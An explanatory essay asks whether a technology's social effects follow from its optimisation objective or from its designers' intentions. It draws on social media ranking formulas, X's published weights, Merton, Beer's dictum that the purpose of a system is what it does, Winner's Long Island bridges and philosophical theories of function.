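# Whether a technology's optimisation objective or its designers' intentions determine its social effects

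## What the question asks

The people who build a technology usually mean it to do some good. They or their company usually also choose a metric and adjust the technology to raise it. Many critics of the technology industry hold that this metric, not the good intention, determines the technology's effects on society. They argue most about social media, and AI is the newest case.

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, is a prominent advocate of this view. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) contrasted the "possible" of a new technology, meaning the good it could do, with the "probable", meaning what the incentives behind it will lead to. For social media, the possible was giving everyone a voice and helping people connect. Harris traced the probable to a business model that maximises engagement, and listed the results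 as doom-scrolling, addiction, political division and distraction. He said these were already obvious to him in 2017. He then argued that AI could bring new antibiotics and materials, but that its probable effects follow from a race between companies that rewards shortcuts on safety.

Harris (2017) described meeting the problem at his own start-up, Apture, in *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford University. Apture's software let readers of a website highlight something on the page and learn more about it. Harris wanted to help people learn, and he used that aim to recruit a team of 12. But Apture sold the software to The Economist as a way to keep readers on its website for longer. Harris could not admit this gap to himself until he and some fellow founders started Doubt Club, a confidential group in which they could voice misgivings about their companies. He thought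 Facebook was in the same position, because its leaders sincerely wanted to make the world "more open and connected" but its share price depended on how much attention it captured.

The Apture story shows that a founder can want one thing and sell another, but not that readers were worse off. Someone who stays on a page to read an explanation may well learn from it, and Harris gave no figures on whether readers benefited or were harmed. When a product is measured by something other than its designer's aim, that is a reason to check whether its effects also differ from the aim, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

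The same goes for the TED talk, which presented young people's anxiety and depression as a result of the engagement business model. Researchers still dispute how much social media contributes to these problems. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes one such disagreement: Jonathan Haidt believes that social media is one of the two leading drivers of the teenage mental health crisis, while Jeff Hancock believes that it is one of many contributing factors and also has benefits.

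### The terms

Harris speaks mostly of incentives. An incentive is whatever rewards a company, such as advertising revenue. An engineer cannot tune a program to an incentive directly, so the argument requires more specific terms.

The *optimisation objective* is the measurable quantity that people try to increase by adjusting a system or the organisation running it. A company has objectives at several levels, from annual revenue down to the terms of a formula. For example, according to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), YouTube's objective for its recommendations is expected watch time, with an ignored video counting as zero and a video abandoned after a minute counting as one minute.

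*Designers' intentions* are the effects that the people who build or direct a technology mean it to have. Intentions can be mixed, as when the engineers of a photo feed want friends to keep in touch while its owner wants to overtake a rival. The *intended benefit* is only the good outcome that the designers aim at for users or society, which in this example is friends keeping in touch.

A computer cannot observe friendship, so the feed's engineers need a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. They might count comments between friends. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy describe this practice as common in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Platforms often say they want to show items that users find interesting, but the three knew of no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it. Platforms use likes, comments and reshares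 instead. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls such signals "only a crude proxy" for what users get out of a service, which platforms rarely measure directly.

*Engagement* is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. It is useful to a company because it provides feedback on every post in the feed. The company may care about revenue or contented users, but as Narayanan points out, it has no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment affects those goals.

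The *ranking algorithm* is the program that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the usual core of such a program. It predicts how likely the user is to react to an item in various ways, multiplies each prediction by a *weight*, which sets how much that behaviour counts, and adds up the results:

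score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for comments × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose the photo feed has two posts to rank. A holiday picture has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. A political quarrel has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If both weights are 1, the picture scores 0.11 and the quarrel 0.07, so the picture goes on top. If an engineer raises the weight for comments to 5, the picture scores 0.15 and the quarrel 0.19, so the quarrel goes on top whether or not anyone wanted more quarrels.

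In an *A/B test*, a company gives randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compares them with the rest. The photo feed's engineers could give the higher comment weight to 1% of users and see whether those users write more comments. *R3-VAE* (2026) reports an A/B test of a new recommendation method. Users who got the new method spent an average of 2,672 seconds a day on the service, 1.6% more than the 2,630 seconds for users who got an older one. The test also counted how many documents users spent more than ten seconds on. Neither number measures whether users were glad of the extra 42 seconds.

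### Three claims

The claim that a technology's optimisation objective matters more than its designers' intentions can mean at least three things, and people who argue for it often shift between these meanings.

The claim that a technology's objective determines its social effects can be a causal one, meaning that the objective produces those effects. Justin Rosenstein (2026) argues this way in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*. He helped create Facebook's like button and hoped it would connect friends. He argues that it became a tool for capturing attention because addiction is more profitable than connection.

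Saying that the objective determines a technology's social effects can also mean that someone who knows the objective will forecast those effects better than someone who knows the designers' intentions. Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, quoted the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." Harris argued that people could already predict the effects of generative AI from the incentives behind it.

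Or it can be a claim that we should judge designers by the objective they set, whatever they meant by it. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy do not believe that the builders of feeds want to harm anyone, but still hold them responsible for what the feeds do. STRIPED (2026), a public health programme at Harvard, describes feeds in a primer for judges as "product designs built to maximize time and advertising revenue", and says courts need to separate a platform's design from its users' content to decide whether a harm was foreseeable.

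You can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. A company that tunes its feed for engagement probably also makes its money from advertising, has many users and faces rivals that tune their feeds the same way. If one of those other features caused the harm, the objective would still be a good predictor of it. Narayanan argues that many effects of social media emerge from users and algorithms acting on each other, and that engineers have very little control over those effects. If so, an objective could cause effects that nobody could have forecast from it.

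The claim about judgement needs a moral or legal premise on top of the facts. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy give the example of the United States in the early 1960s, when deaths per mile driven rose partly because cars had become heavier and partly because of styling choices such as chrome interiors. The manufacturers made these choices to sell cars, and none set out to hurt anyone. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the stylists did wrong.

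### A strong and a weak form

The strong form of the causal claim is that designers' intentions make no further difference once the objective is in place. If cynical designers replaced well-meaning ones and kept the objective, society would end up in the same condition. Rosenstein comes close to this claim in writing that "no matter how good intentions are, you get what you incentivize". Harris also came close in 2017, when he said that whatever the platforms profess beyond capturing attention is "a dream".

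The weak form is that the objective has a substantial effect of its own, so changing it and nothing else would noticeably change the social effects. Intentions, users and competitors could also matter. Harris's 2025 position fits this form better, since he called the harms of social media the result of specific design choices that companies could have made differently. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) also fits. It describes systems that work as designed but optimise signals that diverge from what people value, and it attributes the damage partly to feedback between users and algorithms.

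One of Harris's own examples is a problem for the strong form. Snapchat, a messaging app, shows two friends a "streak", the number of days in a row on which they have exchanged messages. Harris thought this manipulative, but he thought the same counter would be fine in a meditation app because the user wants to meditate every day. Yet in the same session he remarked that meditation apps, too, need people to come back daily. If both apps aim at daily use and only one of them does harm, the objective alone does not determine the effect. How closely the objective matches what the user wants also matters. This is an intuition about two products, not a measurement, and it gives little support to the view that designers' intentions determine the effects, because the two cases differ in the user's goal rather than the designer's.

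Even the weak form can be false for a given effect. In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) argues that messy, unpredictable human behaviour shapes the course a technology finally takes. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, conclude that changes in ranking can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Either these effects are small or the usual experiments are too weak to find them.

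### The comparison that would settle the causal claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories, popular with social scientists and statisticians, that treat a cause as something we can manipulate to change its effect. Philosophers have found many difficulties in these theories, but the theories offer a practical way to handle a causal dispute, which is to ask what else would change if somebody changed the supposed cause. Harris does roughly this when he invites his audience to imagine the last ten years replayed with healthier incentives. A complete test also requires imagining those years with the same incentives but different people in charge.

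The first comparison changes the objective while keeping the intentions fixed. For example, the photo feed's staff stay and have the same hopes for it, but they now rank posts by what users say they want to see instead of by predicted comments. The second changes the intentions while keeping the objective fixed. Founders who hoped to bring friends together might hand over to owners who care only about revenue but keep the same formula and weights. The new owners' intentions could still influence decisions the formula leaves open, such as which features to launch or what to do about a report of harm.

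| Do the effects change with the objective? | Do the effects change with the intentions? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The strong form holds |
| Yes | Yes | The weak form may hold; the strong form fails |
| No | Yes | Intentions matter and the objective does not |
| No | No | The cause lies elsewhere, for example with users or competitors |

If both the objective and the designers' intentions affect social outcomes, the next question is which matters more. This is hard to answer because changes in objectives and changes in intentions have no common unit. It would be unfair, for example, to compare a small adjustment to one weight with a complete change of ownership. The best one can do is to compare changes of the size that really occur, and to measure the same social effect over the same period for both.

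Real cases seldom allow both comparisons. Changing the objective is easier, because platforms run A/B tests all the time and outside researchers can sometimes re-rank a feed themselves, as they did with tweets in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Even then, much else may change with it. Several platforms have given some users a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Cunningham and colleagues note that these feeds usually kept some quality filters, that the normal feeds contained many terms besides predicted engagement, and that the tests measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who write the posts. A/B tests also assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, a limit that running a longer test can't remove. Narayanan points out that if a feed undermines democracy,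 it does so for both groups in the test and for people who never use the platform, so comparing the groups can miss the harm entirely.

Changing the intentions alone is even harder, because nobody can assign motives to engineers at random. The closest substitute is a change of owner or chief executive, but a new owner is likely to change the objective and the staff too. Intentions are also hard to observe. Harris misjudged what his own company was really about, even though he had every reason to want to know. Public statements are a poor guide, because a stated mission has other uses. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe the early platforms' civic ideals as highly motivating for employees and investors.

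Somebody chooses the objective, which complicates the question. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) argues that specifying an objective immediately involves value judgements, such as how much one goal should count against another. The engineer who raised the comment weight from 1 to 5 may have done so because she believed that comments bring friends closer. If so, her intention changed the feed through the weight. Cunningham and colleagues list ethical concerns among the reasons platforms add quality measures to their rankings. But designers do not choose freely. At Apture, the objective came from what the customer would pay for. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy studied five platforms and concluded that their feeds differ mainly because the companies make money in different ways.

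Designers' intentions can affect the objective, so the two are not independent. Two companies with different objectives probably have different intentions too, so simply comparing the companies cannot separate the two influences. The strong form of the claim is only that intentions don't matter once the objective is in place, which is compatible with intentions having an effect by changing the objective.

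## Deciding what a technology is for

People who disagree about a technology's effects often start by disagreeing about its purpose. A critic calls a social media feed a tool for capturing attention, its makers call it a way to keep up with friends, and both talk as if the right description would settle how the feed affects people. They disagree partly because some people base purpose on the makers' intentions, and others on the system's behaviour, its physical design or the reasons people kept making it.

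### Purposes and surprises

The sociologist Robert Merton defined a purpose as whatever the people acting had in mind. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), he asked why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not expect, and listed five causes.

Merton's first cause of unanticipated consequences was ignorance. Some knowledge is out of reach, and some would take more time and effort than people can spare before they have to act. The second was error, as when people repeat what worked last time without noticing that circumstances have changed. The third was the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they give no thought to later ones. Merton's example of this turning out well was Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which self-interested traders benefit the public without meaning to. Basic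 values can have the same effect, because a person who acts from duty does not weigh the consequences. Here Merton drew on Max Weber's account of Protestants who worked hard and spent little for religious reasons, grew rich, and became less austere as a result. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers had helped trade unions to spread, and that the unions then slowed the trend Marx had forecast.

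An effect can be anticipated without being intended, as when a bus company foresees exhaust fumes. So Merton's first two causes may explain what the builders of social media did in the early years, but they explain less once people have complained loudly about the results. Someone who keeps a ranking formula after hearing the complaints may think the critics are wrong, but has been warned about the problem.

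Merton also saw that stated purposes are poor evidence of what people intended, since people revise them afterwards. His example was a rider who fell off his horse and declared that he was "simply dismounting".

### What the system does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, proposed ignoring such declarations. His dictum was that the purpose of a system is what it does, often shortened to POSIWID. In a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called this a "bald fact" and a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* quotes the companion remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do "what it constantly fails to do".

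Beer meant something milder than most people who now repeat the phrase. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that "a good observer" will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he applied this to his own annoyances. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the parts for the old ones arrived. The company might have seen a system for tying up little capital in stock, but Beer, as a customer, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. Beer admitted that these examples might be absurd, but he used them to show that a system's purpose depends on who is observing it.

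The popular version of Beer's idea adds a claim about design that Beer did not make. Anil Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends assuming, as a useful starting point for analysis, that a system's outputs or impacts are "precisely what it was designed to do". A reader who forgets that this is only a starting point will conclude that every bad result was planned.

Scott Alexander criticised the dictum "the purpose of a system is what it does" in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argued, a cancer hospital would exist to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York's buses would exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital's staff try to cure everyone but often fail because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers. Alexander objected that the dictum treats failures and side effects as purposes, and that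 people mostly use it to accuse their opponents of wanting whatever went wrong.

Many readers replied, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most common defence of the dictum was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but the dictum states it as a rule. Other readers cited the systems thinker Donella Meadows, who held that we deduce purposes "from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". Alexander accepted this way of talking for a system that nobody designed and that has no people in it. For social systems, he thought it ignored good evidence, such as what officials say they want and who lobbied them.

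Alexander tested a claimed purpose by whether it predicts what people will do. Suppose the hospital's cure rate is on course to rise from 66% to 70%. If the hospital's purpose were to cure 66%, a manager might propose getting a certain Dr Smith to relapse into alcoholism to bring the rate back down. Her colleagues would call her insane and fire her. But if she proposed a cheap and easy way to cure more people, they would eventually adopt it. Alexander saw no use in calling "cure two-thirds" a purpose when only "cure as many as possible" predicts what the hospital's managers will do.

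A reader named Joost de Wit defended the dictum by pointing to constraints. The hospital has a particular budget, staff of doctors and set of approved medicines, and a system designed to cure 99% of patients would look wholly different. Alexander replied that hospital managers cannot change these constraints. Insurers and donors decide how much money there is, as do Congress and the president above them. You could widen the system to include the whole United States, but then the dictum wouldn't help you analyse anything smaller.

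A reader of Astral Codex Ten who also disliked the misuse of the dictum gave a better reply, arguing that a hospital may have no strong incentive to do better than the average hospital, just as a grocer may stock less tasty produce if it keeps longer and still sells. Alexander's test can check this if the choice is harder than the one he used. For example, a new drug might raise the cure rate to 70% but end a lucrative kind of surgery. If the managers turned it down, the prediction based on "cure as many as possible" would be wrong. Nobody could have learned that from the hospital's mission statement or its cure rate.

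The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a similar test, based on the Catholic principle of double effect: would the system happily switch if it could do the good without the bad? Alexander liked this but asked who "the system" was. At a charity with a highly paid chief executive, the board, staff and donors might gladly switch to paying the executive nothing, but the executive would not. In the hospital, the doctors might want the new drug and the finance director might not. If so, the hospital has no single purpose, and the useful question is who gets to decide.

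These tests bring purpose close to what the previous section called an optimisation objective, because they depend on what an organisation adjusts itself to get more of. They also distinguish this from the results. Political quarrels rose to the top of the photo feed when the weight on comments was raised. An observer may call quarrels the feed's purpose under Beer's dictum, but they are a side effect under Sargeant's test if the engineers would gladly accept a change that reduced quarrels without reducing comments or revenue.

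But a side effect can still be regular and serious. One reader thought the dictum had nothing to do with intentions and meant only that a system "can be relied upon to consistently produce this outcome", as if someone had designed it to. This reading is the most useful for judging the claim about optimisation objectives, because it is a factual claim that people can check without settling the system's purpose. Another reader, Rob, said that people who keep a system going once they know its outcomes have tacitly accepted them. That is a judgement about responsibility and needs different support.

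If "purpose" just means "what the system does", then a system's purpose always matches its effects by definition. In that sense of the word, saying that a feed divides people because division is its purpose only repeats that it divides people, without explaining why.

### Politics in the design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways in which a technology can be political. Sometimes people settle a dispute within a community by designing or arranging a device in one way when they could have chosen another. Other technologies are inherently political because they seem to require certain social relationships, or at least to fit them much better than others. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which in his view requires a centralised, rigid chain of command as long as it exists. He contrasted it with looser cases such as solar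 power, which its advocates considered more compatible with a democratic society but which does not require one.

Winner's famous example of politics built into a design was the bridges of Long Island. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s on, put about two hundred low overpasses across his parkways. Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off those roads, and so to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach. If that is right, Moses built his intention into the bridges, and they continued to have the effect he wanted after he was gone.

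In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced the story to its source and found very little evidence for it. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Almost half a century after the event, Koppelman recalled buying a yardstick, measuring a bridge at eleven feet at the kerb and guessing the rest.

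Joerges also argued that the bridges could not have had the effect Winner thought they had. Park authorities throughout the country had kept buses and lorries off parkways since the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. He found only one apparent exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a heated debate. Buses could therefore hardly have used the Long Island parkways, whatever the height of the bridges. Visitors could take ordinary roads or the railway, which had linked Manhattan with Long Island since 1877. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been expensive and pointless.

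The dispute continued after Joerges. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, according to a Washington Post article that History News Network's *Fact Check* reprints in part. He found that Moses's were substantially lower and concluded that Shapiro had been right. The historian Kenneth Jackson still rejects the story, citing a landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design who said the height was due to cost. But low bridges save money on any parkway, so cost alone does not explain why these were lower than the others.

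The measurements make it more likely that Moses meant to keep buses out. They do not show that the bridges kept anyone from the beach, because a ban already kept buses out. At most, a low bridge made the ban harder to reverse. Other barriers are easier to document. Caro reported that Moses vetoed a rail branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses called the 80-cent one-way fare "a major deterrent" that drove low-income families to Coney Island.

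Winner still tells the story in the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* (2020), where he places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway rather than the parkways. He adds that whatever one thinks of Moses's bridges, they can inspire people to look for other political artefacts. He had once told Joerges in an interview that his point was "not explanatory" and concerned political choices. That is a fair defence of a parable, but it means he can no longer use the bridges as evidence of what a designer's intention can do.

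Another of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that could pick a row in a single pass. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. Winner reported that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. He did not attribute this to a plot. The researchers wanted a machine that worked, and they were part of a system in which research regularly favoured large growers. Joerges granted that Winner thought the most important cases "transcend the simple categories of 'intended' and 'unintended' altogether", but noted that everyone remembers the example of the bridges.

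### Purposes that users supply

In a 2008 essay, the philosopher of technology Don Ihde used the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that designers can determine what a technology is for. He modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the belief that an author's intention fixes what a poem means. Inventors built early typewriters to help blind people write, but sighted typists came to use them in offices. Users also found their own purposes for the telephone. Ihde thought this was normal, because what a technology becomes depends on its materials and on the people and culture that adopt it, as well as on its designer.

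His argument counts against inferring a technology's effects from its makers' good intentions. It also counts against inferring them from the optimisation objective, since users can respond to a feed in ways that no engineer planned. But it is weaker in this case, because while an inventor has no control over a typewriter once it is sold, a feed's engineers can watch what users do and change the weights the next week. If users find a new use that lowers engagement, the engineers can discourage it. An objective can therefore keep shaping how people use a technology after its release, unlike a designer's original intention.

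### Theories of function

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what it means for an artefact to have a function. A good theory has to distinguish a thing's function from what it merely happens to do, and to allow for things that break, since a kettle with a burnt-out element is still for boiling water.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give designers a central place in *Technical Functions* (2010). They start from a *use plan*, a series of actions in which someone uses an object to reach a goal. You can say that a kettle's function is to boil water if three conditions hold:

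- You believe that the kettle can boil water and that this helps the plan to succeed.
- You can justify those beliefs.
- The people who developed the plan chose the kettle for this capacity and passed the plan on to others.

Under this requirement for justification, a founder who only hopes that a feed will bring people together has not given it that function.

The theory also allows one product to have different functions under different plans. Tristan Harris's start-up Apture made software that let readers look things up, and sold it to publishers as a way to keep those readers on the page. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the software could have had both functions, as long as people had good grounds to believe it could do both, and nobody would need to decide which was its true purpose.

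Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) instead defines a thing's *proper function* by history, as what earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them came to exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it is why animals with hearts survived. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but fertilising one is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today. This is a direct counterexample to Beer's remark about what a system constantly fails to do.

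Beth Preston applies a similar idea to artefacts, most fully in *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), and gives users a large part in determining their functions. Manufacturers first made pipe cleaners for smokers, but now make many of them for children's crafts because people buy them for that. Craft has therefore become a function of pipe cleaners, although no designer planned it. Opening paint tins is not a function of screwdrivers in this sense, because nobody manufactures them for that reason. New inventions are difficult for the theory to explain because they have no history. Millikan holds that a prototype derives its function from its designer's intention, while Preston denies that it has a proper function yet.

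The historical approach supports Alexander's answer about the cancer hospital without relying on what anyone there wants. People build more hospitals because hospitals cure patients, not because a third of the patients die. The approach also supports much of the critics' case against the photo feed without accusing anyone of bad faith. If companies kept and copied engagement ranking because it held users' attention, then holding attention is its function, whatever the engineers hoped for. The quarrels are part of that function only if they help to explain why companies kept the ranking, for example by attracting comments that brought people back.

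| Where the purpose lies | What would show that the feed is for holding attention | When quarrels would be part of its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In what the system does | Users stay longer | Whenever an observer picks them out |
| In what its managers choose when goals conflict | They give up other goals to keep users longer | If they would refuse to remove quarrels at no cost |
| In the designers' plan | They chose the ranking for this capacity, with good reason to think it had it | If they chose it to start quarrels |
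| In the history of copying | Companies kept the ranking because it held attention | If quarrels helped it to survive |

A critic could confirm every entry in the middle column and still not know whether the feed makes its users more hostile to each other. Technology can have effects that nobody intended, as it did for the tomato growers. Moses may well have lowered his bridges to stop buses, but the law already kept buses off the road, so his purpose may have had no effect.

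## Finding out what a system is optimised for

Engineers adjust a feed to raise certain numbers, and outsiders can sometimes find out which ones. This is easier than agreeing on what the feed is for, but a feed usually has several objectives. Its staff could truthfully say they optimise it for comments, time spent, the number of people who return each day and revenue, because each number guides a different kind of decision. A critic who names one and a spokesperson who names another may both be right.

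### Levels of objective

The narrowest objective is the *prediction target*, the behaviour that a model learns to predict from past records, such as whether a user will comment on a post. Training makes these predictions more accurate but does not produce more comments. X, formerly Twitter, has a model that predicts complaints about posts as well as likes, and X does not want more complaints. So you cannot tell what a feed promotes from a list of its prediction targets.

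What a social media feed is optimised for depends on its *ranking formula*, a weighted sum of the model's predictions about each post. A predicted complaint can lower a post's score. Engineers can change a weight without retraining the model.

Managers then use a *launch metric* to decide which product changes to keep. Cunningham and colleagues describe launch tests that typically last one or two weeks and track measures such as clicks and the number of items seen. Teams may also have 6- to 12-month goals, which they check by comparing most users with a holdout group that did not get the new features. A launch metric can matter even if it is not in the formula. If the photo feed's engineers try fifty sets of weights and their managers keep whichever set raises time spent, they have optimised the feed for time spent, even though the formula includes only likes and comments.

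The broadest objective is the *commercial aim*, such as revenue or the number of daily users.

A company's objectives at different levels can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube change that pushed down videos classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. A manager judging the change at three weeks would have cancelled something that was good for the company. Facebook found the opposite pattern when it gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. They were more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Narayanan describes a similar result for Facebook notifications, which raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

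These conflicts affect what a critic should ask for. If a feed does harm because managers judge changes after only two weeks, longer tests might reduce the harm without changing the company's commercial aim. If the harm comes from the aim itself, longer tests will only help the company pursue it better.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A large platform has too many posts to score them all for every user. Twitter put its total at roughly 500 million tweets a day. Narayanan explains that a fast, rough program therefore gathers a few hundred candidates first. A slower model then predicts what the user would do with each one, based on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. The model predicts individual behaviour poorly, since users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a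 little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan argues that it is much better at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

The program then works out each post's weighted sum, makes some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, and sorts the posts by score.

Twitter published its weights in a 2023 code release. Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release, and wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the April 2023 version. The table applies the main weights to two invented posts, a photograph of a heron and a taunt aimed at cyclists, using invented percentages for the model's predictions about one user.

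| Behaviour | Weight | Heron: chance | Heron: points | Taunt: chance | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
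| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| Total | | | 0.148 | | 0.289 |

The taunt ranks first because of its predicted replies, although it has fewer than half as many predicted likes as the heron and six times as much predicted negative feedback. But small changes in the predictions can reverse the order. If the taunt's chance of negative feedback were 0.5% instead of 0.3%, it would score 0.141 and the heron would rank first.

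### How X ranks posts now

X released new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The working weights followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security site. A like still counted 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5. Copying a post's link counted 20. X had also split negative feedback into "not interested" (−43.2), blocking the author (−31.2) and muting the author (−58.8), while reporting a post counted −234.

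With these weights, the heron scores 0.056 and the taunt 0.004, if all the negative feedback is "not interested" and we leave out replies that the author engages with, which are not on Antipov's list. The heron also scores higher if the negative feedback is blocks or mutes. The predictions are the same as before, so the order changed only because the weights did.

There is an exception for friends. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts by someone the user follows and who follows back. Hutchinson (2026) reported this change in July in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. If both posts came from such a friend, the taunt would again outscore the other post, by 0.454 to 0.116.

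The rest of the system resembles the one Narayanan described. According to JOPR, one program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, called Phoenix, looks for promising posts from strangers. Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post, and their weighted sum is the post's score. Further rules multiply the scores of most posts from strangers by 0.75, reduce the scores of repeated posts by one author and raise those of some little-known authors. The system picks 50 posts but shows 35, because safety checks after the ranking may remove some.

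Many readers of the August code thought that one report cancelled 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so for an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Large weights often compensate for rare behaviour, so they don't directly measure how much a company cares about that behaviour.

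### How the evidence misleads

Published code shows how a system fits together, but it may leave out the weights that determine its results. In 2023 Twitter kept its weights outside the code because it changed them so often. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* recounts that outsiders who searched the code concluded that a like counted for more than a retweet, and that Twitter replied that those weights were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive. The correct weights soon changed too. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table above.

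X has continued to change its algorithm since the August release. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. Mick also found that X had written a rule to ignore predicted replies when a post seems written to attract them. One switch for the rule was missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

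A reader of the code also lacks the data the model was trained on. Narayanan considers this data much more important than the code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms tend to behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The missing data matters more now that X relies on one large model. helloai, in *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, quotes X's statement that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A bias that an engineer once had to write as a rule could now be in the trained model, where reading the code would not reveal it. The code on X's servers may also differ from the published version. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to compare the two, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

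Internal documents can reveal what a company knew and which options it rejected. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking, including its 2018 weights, comes from documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked. These are only a selection of the company's documents, and they go out of date. Narayanan found few from after the first half of 2020 and could not tell whether Facebook had made major changes to the weights since. An internal memo may also give only one team's opinion.

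Launch decisions are better evidence of priorities, because they show what managers gave up. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train a model that identified posts as "bad for the world", and ranked those posts lower. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. Narayanan's account suggests that Facebook limited how many visits it would lose for better posts. Facebook still seems to have cared about more than visits, since it could have launched nothing. Launch records omit ideas that engineers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

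Staff targets don't necessarily show what the whole company wants. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A company that doesn't want clicks for their own sake may still set such targets, because it can measure short-run engagement within weeks and has given a different team the job of protecting quality.

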